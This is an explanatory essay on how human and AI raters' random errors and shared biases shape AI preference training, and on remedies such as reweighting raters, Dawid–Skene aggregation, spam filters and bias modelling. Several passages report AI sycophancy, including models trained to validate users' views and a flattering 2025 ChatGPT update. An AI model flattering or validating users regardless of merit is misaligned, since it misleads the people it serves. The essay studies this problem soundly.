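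These results fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that preference training can either increase or reduce sycophancy, but they are evidence against raters being its main source. That evidence is limited because the models are small and other AI systems generated much of the material used for supervised fine-tuning. Those systems had been through preference training, so raters' biases could have reached the new models indirectly. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because the developers of the leading models do not publish their training data.

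Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI system to write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views, although the request had not mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained some copies of a small model using an AI judge that followed these instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite qualities.

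For all 20 qualities, the model trained to favour the quality inappropriately agreed with users more often than the one trained to favour its opposite. The average gap was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps of training and grew to 2.95 points after 1,000. The researchers had chosen qualities that were likely to produce this result. When they picked 20 qualities at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. So the experiment shows that written instructions can create a shared bias, but not how often they do. AI judges may add less noise than people, as their high agreement in *TaP* suggests, but judges that follow the same instructions can all make the same mistake.

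## When to reweight the people who supply AI preference data

Developers can respond to raters' mistakes by hiring more raters, by giving some raters less influence, or by correcting for a bias during training. Which of these helps depends on what the raters are judging and whether their errors are random or shared.

### What the raters are judging

Suppose raters compare two AI answers to a patient's question about a new medicine. The answers give different doses, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's leaflet. One also explains the treatment better. Raters can't look that up, but doctors and nurses explain treatments every day and may notice problems that other people miss. Only one answer mentions a rare and frightening side effect that the patient didn't ask about. Two people who agree on how rare it is, and on how upsetting the news would be, can still disagree about whether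 to mention it, because they value candour and peace of mind differently.

A developer can test raters on doses with questions whose answers are known and give more weight to those who do well. The developer can also compare raters' judgments of explanations with those of experienced clinicians, but clinicians may share errors, as economists may. No test can show whose values are correct on the side effect. If people who pass a medical quiz tend to favour candour, giving them extra weight only gives their values more influence. The developer can still make sure that every rater knows how rare the side effect is.

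A question such as "Which answer is better?" mixes all three judgments, so the developer should first ask about them separately. Vague criteria cause a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently, so the developer should clarify the instructions rather than reweight the raters.

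### Testing for noise and shared bias

A developer can detect random error by having the same person answer some comparisons again, whether after a few days, with the order of the two answers swapped, or with the prompt reworded but its meaning unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of them, the scores were at least 15 points apart. People's demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer can't tell from a profile who will be inconsistent.

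Repeating a comparison can't reveal a shared bias, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it again next week. To detect the bias, the developer needs comparisons where the better answer is known, including some where the suspected bias favours the worse one. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading scores 70% if that answer is better in 70 of 100 test comparisons, but only 50% if it is better in 50. All of that person's mistakes favour the longer answer.

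AI judges need this kind of test too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying that method to new data.

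A developer with no answer key can give some randomly chosen raters more time or relevant sources and compare their choices with everyone else's. Suppose 60% of raters without the extra help think answer A is more accurate than answer B. If 70% of those given reliable sources agree, the sources probably reduced guessing. If only 40% agree, many raters had been making the same mistake. On a question of values, a difference between the groups would show that people's preferences depended on facts they hadn't known.

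Random assignment could also test whether stressful work shifts raters' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that contractors may move people between labelling harmful material and ranking ordinary answers, so a developer could randomise which job comes first. Outsiders can't easily study this with existing datasets, because they don't reliably identify raters and often lack records of their other tasks.

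### Inferring competence from agreement

Known answers are expensive to obtain, so people who collect labels often estimate raters' competence from the labels alone. Many methods for this build on one that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It typically starts by treating the majority's answer to each question as correct. It then scores each rater against those answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The full version estimates a separate error rate for each rater and each possible true answer, so it can account for a rater who catches most harmful requests but also flags many harmless ones.

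Dawid–Skene can be more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators per item, whose error rates differed between two categories of item. Majority voting recovered the right label 79.4% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.1%. According to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), a vote with accurate weights is the best possible method if judges' errors are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. The paper shows that this no longer holds when judges share errors.

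Dawid–Skene can fail badly when most raters share a bias. In a small example, five raters judge 100 comparisons, and the longer answer is worse in 30 of them. Four raters always choose the longer answer, while the fifth is always right. Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote, so 30 of its initial labels are wrong. Measured against those labels, the four biased raters score 100% and the accurate one scores 70%. Giving the four more weight produces the same labels again, so the method stops with all 30 errors in place and the most accurate rater rated lowest.

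Weighting votes by these scores can give the wrong result on comparisons that a simple vote would have got right. A standard rule weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rater's estimated accuracy. An accuracy of 99% means a weight of about 4.6, and 70% means about 0.85. Suppose one of the four, scored at 99%, judges a comparison alongside five careful raters whom the method has scored at 70%. If the longer answer is worse, the one vote for it outweighs the five votes against it.

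Ten test comparisons in which the longer answer is known to be worse would expose the problem, because the careful rater would get all ten right and the other four would get none. The surprisingly popular method might also help, if the careful rater expected the others to choose the longer answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, barely better than its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Across four datasets, neither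 Dawid–Skene nor accuracy-weighted voting closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. The judges were AI models, so this doesn't show how strongly human raters' errors are related, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

Anthropologists use closely related models to infer what members of a culture believe when there is no answer key. The models suit that purpose well because they recover the belief a group shares, but someone training an AI system on questions of fact needs to know whether that belief is true.

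### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Effect on random error | Effect on shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| More raters of the same kind | Reduces it | None |
| Dropping or down-weighting raters | Reduces it if the unreliable raters are correctly identified | Helps only if the remaining raters are less biased |
| Expert labels | Reduces it if experts are more consistent | Replaces the raters' bias with any bias experts share |
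| Evidence or training for raters | Usually reduces it | Reduces it if the evidence is sound |
| Modelling the bias during training | Little | Reduces a bias that the developer has identified |
| Simulating informed preferences | Little | Reduces bias that comes from not knowing the facts tested |

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effects of adding raters and of helping them. The raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI system. They came from a pool selected for general competence, without requiring skill at fact-checking. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six ratings was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time on every sentence would have reached about 90%, so people evidently tended to get the same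 sentences wrong. Extra raters would therefore help less than the standard formula predicts.

An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. It judged each sentence up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of verdicts that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This form of competence weighting worked because the researchers had answers to check against and could see where the AI or the people were more accurate. Weighting by overall accuracy would have favoured the AI even on the sentences where people were more reliable.

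They also tried several ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing quotations from relevant web pages with the search results raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Showing the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence produced no clear improvement, because people did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. When the AI is wrong, its verdict can lead all the raters who see it to make the same error. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority verdict of raters who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

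Practice also improved accuracy. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, a bigger improvement than majority voting had produced in the first round. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the full AI output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Raters' need for help can therefore change within a single project.

Presenting both sides of an argument may reduce the influence of a mistaken AI adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single system, even if they had strong prior beliefs. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing raters opposing AI arguments, but they compared debate with no help at all. Debate could well be safer than a single adviser but no better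 than reading the evidence without help.

### Who disappears when developers filter raters

Down-weighting suits labels that are wrong at random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every comparison that agrees with the model being trained and adjusts only those that contradict it. Even with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained by the ordinary method on clean labels. But if most raters chose long answers, a model that learned the same preference would disagree with the careful rater's 30 correct choices, and the method might treat those choices as errors.

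*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes another approach, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree and less to controversial ones. This makes sense if raters disagree out of confusion, but if they disagree because their values differ, the model learns least from the comparisons that show those differences.

Filters that remove people have a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods on two datasets whose creators had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. One dataset had 123 people rating the safety of 350 items, and the other had 207 crowd workers answering 16 questions about their own work. Spammers made up 15% of the first group and 19% of the second. Yet the filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of participants.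 When they removed more, all of them eventually moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants.

These filters usually rely on spammers answering erratically, but most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Suppose the majority rates 80% of requests safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time agrees with the majority 80% of the time, while a conscientious rater from a group with different standards might agree only 70% of the time. A filter that requires 75% agreement would keep the spammer and remove the conscientious rater.

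Hiring more raters per item helps keep minority views in the data. *NUTMEG* (2025), which tries to separate spam from real disagreement between groups, found in simulations that the method needed more labels to estimate smaller groups' opinions accurately. If a group makes up 10% of a large pool and each item goes to three randomly chosen raters, 73% of items will have no rater from that group. With 15 raters per item, the figure falls to 21%.

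It is fairer to remove raters based on evidence other than disagreement. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset on potentially harmful AI-generated images, researchers flagged raters using attention checks, the time they took and how many comments they wrote. They then reviewed the flagged raters by hand, checking the time spent on individual items and whether any inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation. Manual review takes longer than applying a cutoff, but it gives dissenters a chance to stay.

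Developers have less control over ordinary users than over paid raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker AI model, on the assumption that attentive users will choose the stronger one more often. This could identify people who click at random. But if the stronger model also flatters more, people who like flattery will look more attentive than people who dislike it.

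### When experts and ordinary raters disagree

Ordinary raters can miss things that trained people notice. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) studied AI answers to people who had posted about personal problems on Reddit. Two raters recruited from a university counselling programme checked whether each answer endorsed the poster's view of events or of who was to blame, or made the emotions more intense. About three ordinary adults per answer checked for the same things. Their majority judgments caught only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had identified.

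They also rated answers written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those written in the style of a therapist, although in a larger sample the friend-style answers endorsed the poster's view more often. A developer relying on helpfulness ratings would have no reason to prefer either style.

The trained raters are an imperfect benchmark, however. Their agreement with each other on endorsement was only 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary raters barely agreed with each other, so some of their misses were probably random, and a larger group might have caught more. Endorsement can also be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly.

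*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had ten laypeople and five physicians rate AI models' medical answers. The laypeople rated every model favourably and scored the models about the same. For ChatGPT, they tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. But for Gemini, they placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate. With so few participants, the study is better evidence that the two groups judge different things than that laypeople are generally misled.

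The largest of these comparisons concerns literary writing, where it is less clear that experts' judgments should prevail. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 people from leading American graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short passages by AI systems and trained writers, without telling them which was which. When the AI systems had only instructions and examples, the writing-programme readers preferred the AI passage for quality roughly 27% of the time and general readers roughly 57%. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on the complete works of the author it was imitating, the figures rose to 58% and 70%.

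Trained readers marked down passages with detectable signs of AI writing, such as clichés, which bothered general readers much less. Once further training of the AI removed most of these signs, both groups preferred its writing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly found that the gap between expert and lay preferences on quality shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. A gap measured on one generation of AI models may not apply to the next. Where the gap remains, a developer building a tool for novelists has more reason to follow the trained readers than a developer whose customers read for fun.

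### Modelling the bias

Instead of deciding which raters to trust, a developer can keep all of them and estimate how far each one leans. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a number for each rater's bias towards a chosen feature, such as length. In simplified form, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on

quality of A − quality of B + bias × (feature in A − feature in B)

where the feature is 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. When both answers are long, or neither is, the last part is zero and the choice reflects only quality. When one is long and the other isn't, a vote for the long one counts for less if the rater is biased towards length.

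One test used simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of first name. After ordinary training, a model that had used the names equally often used the favoured kind 96% of the time. The new method removed between 81% and 95% of that shift. With 227 real raters, it removed about half of the length that ordinary training had added to answers, with no loss in judged quality.

But developers can't tell from the votes how much of the preference is bias. Suppose two raters favour long answers by 1.2 and 0.8 points. Those are their biases if length is worthless, but if length is worth 0.8 points, their biases are 0.4 and zero. The votes would be the same in both cases, however many the developer collects. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the differences between raters' biases can be inferred from votes, but the level they share can't. By default, their method keeps the feature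 about as common as it was before preference training, and the developer can set another target. They describe the choice of target as a normative one that can't be settled from the labels.

Deleting biased comparisons is simpler but wastes information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model that scored answers with bold text higher 89.0% of the time and answers with lists higher 92.5% of the time. Filtering out comparisons that favoured such formatting reduced the bias but made the reward model much worse on a general test. Methods that modelled the bias brought both figures close to 50%.

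Correcting one bias can also introduce another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised a small model for long answers during training. Its answers got shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They examined 30 published correction methods and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another or lowering quality. They recommend checking the trained model's answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as testing the reward model.

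Simulating informed preferences, which Ahlstrom-Vij proposed for elections, could help when a question mixes facts and values. It would preserve what people know from experience, such as what it is like to go hungry. But it could be wrong about raters for the same reasons it can be wrong about voters. Developers also need it less than governments do, because they can show every rater the facts and record what they choose, which nobody can do with an entire electorate.

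### Equal weight or more weight for experts

The case for giving experts more weight is strongest when other raters can't see the mistakes they are rewarding. Jain and colleagues warn that as AI systems become too capable for people to evaluate, unreliable feedback may reward answers that only look good. The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025, which OpenAI released despite some expert testers' doubts, was a version of this problem. Users could say whether they enjoyed its answers, but they were poorly placed to judge whether those answers encouraged impulsive decisions.

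The best argument for weighting people equally concerns values. Jain and colleagues, who otherwise favour giving AI judges a large role, write that people are by definition more accurate than AI systems on questions of human preference. The same reasoning counts against letting one group of people speak for the rest. A doctor knows more than a patient about a treatment's side effects, but that doesn't make the doctor a better judge of which ones the patient should be willing to live with. Also, if developers remove people with unusual answers, they may never find out that a group of users disagrees.

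Counting every rater equally is not enough to make each user's values count equally, because raters are not a cross-section of the people who use AI. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. They also describe jury learning, a proposal by Gordon and colleagues that keeps dissenting raters' views instead of reducing them to a single majority label. A developer who wants equal representation therefore has to recruit a representative group of raters or give more weight to under-represented people. Those weights would correct for the makeup of the sample, not for differences in competence.

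The two arguments conflict less once the developer separates the questions. For emotional support, clinicians could judge whether an answer endorses the user's account of a quarrel, after testing how well they agree. A representative group of users, each with an equal say, could decide how much endorsement they want from an AI system. But their choice may depend on whether endorsement makes quarrels worse. Chi and colleagues did not measure that, and doing so would require following users over time.
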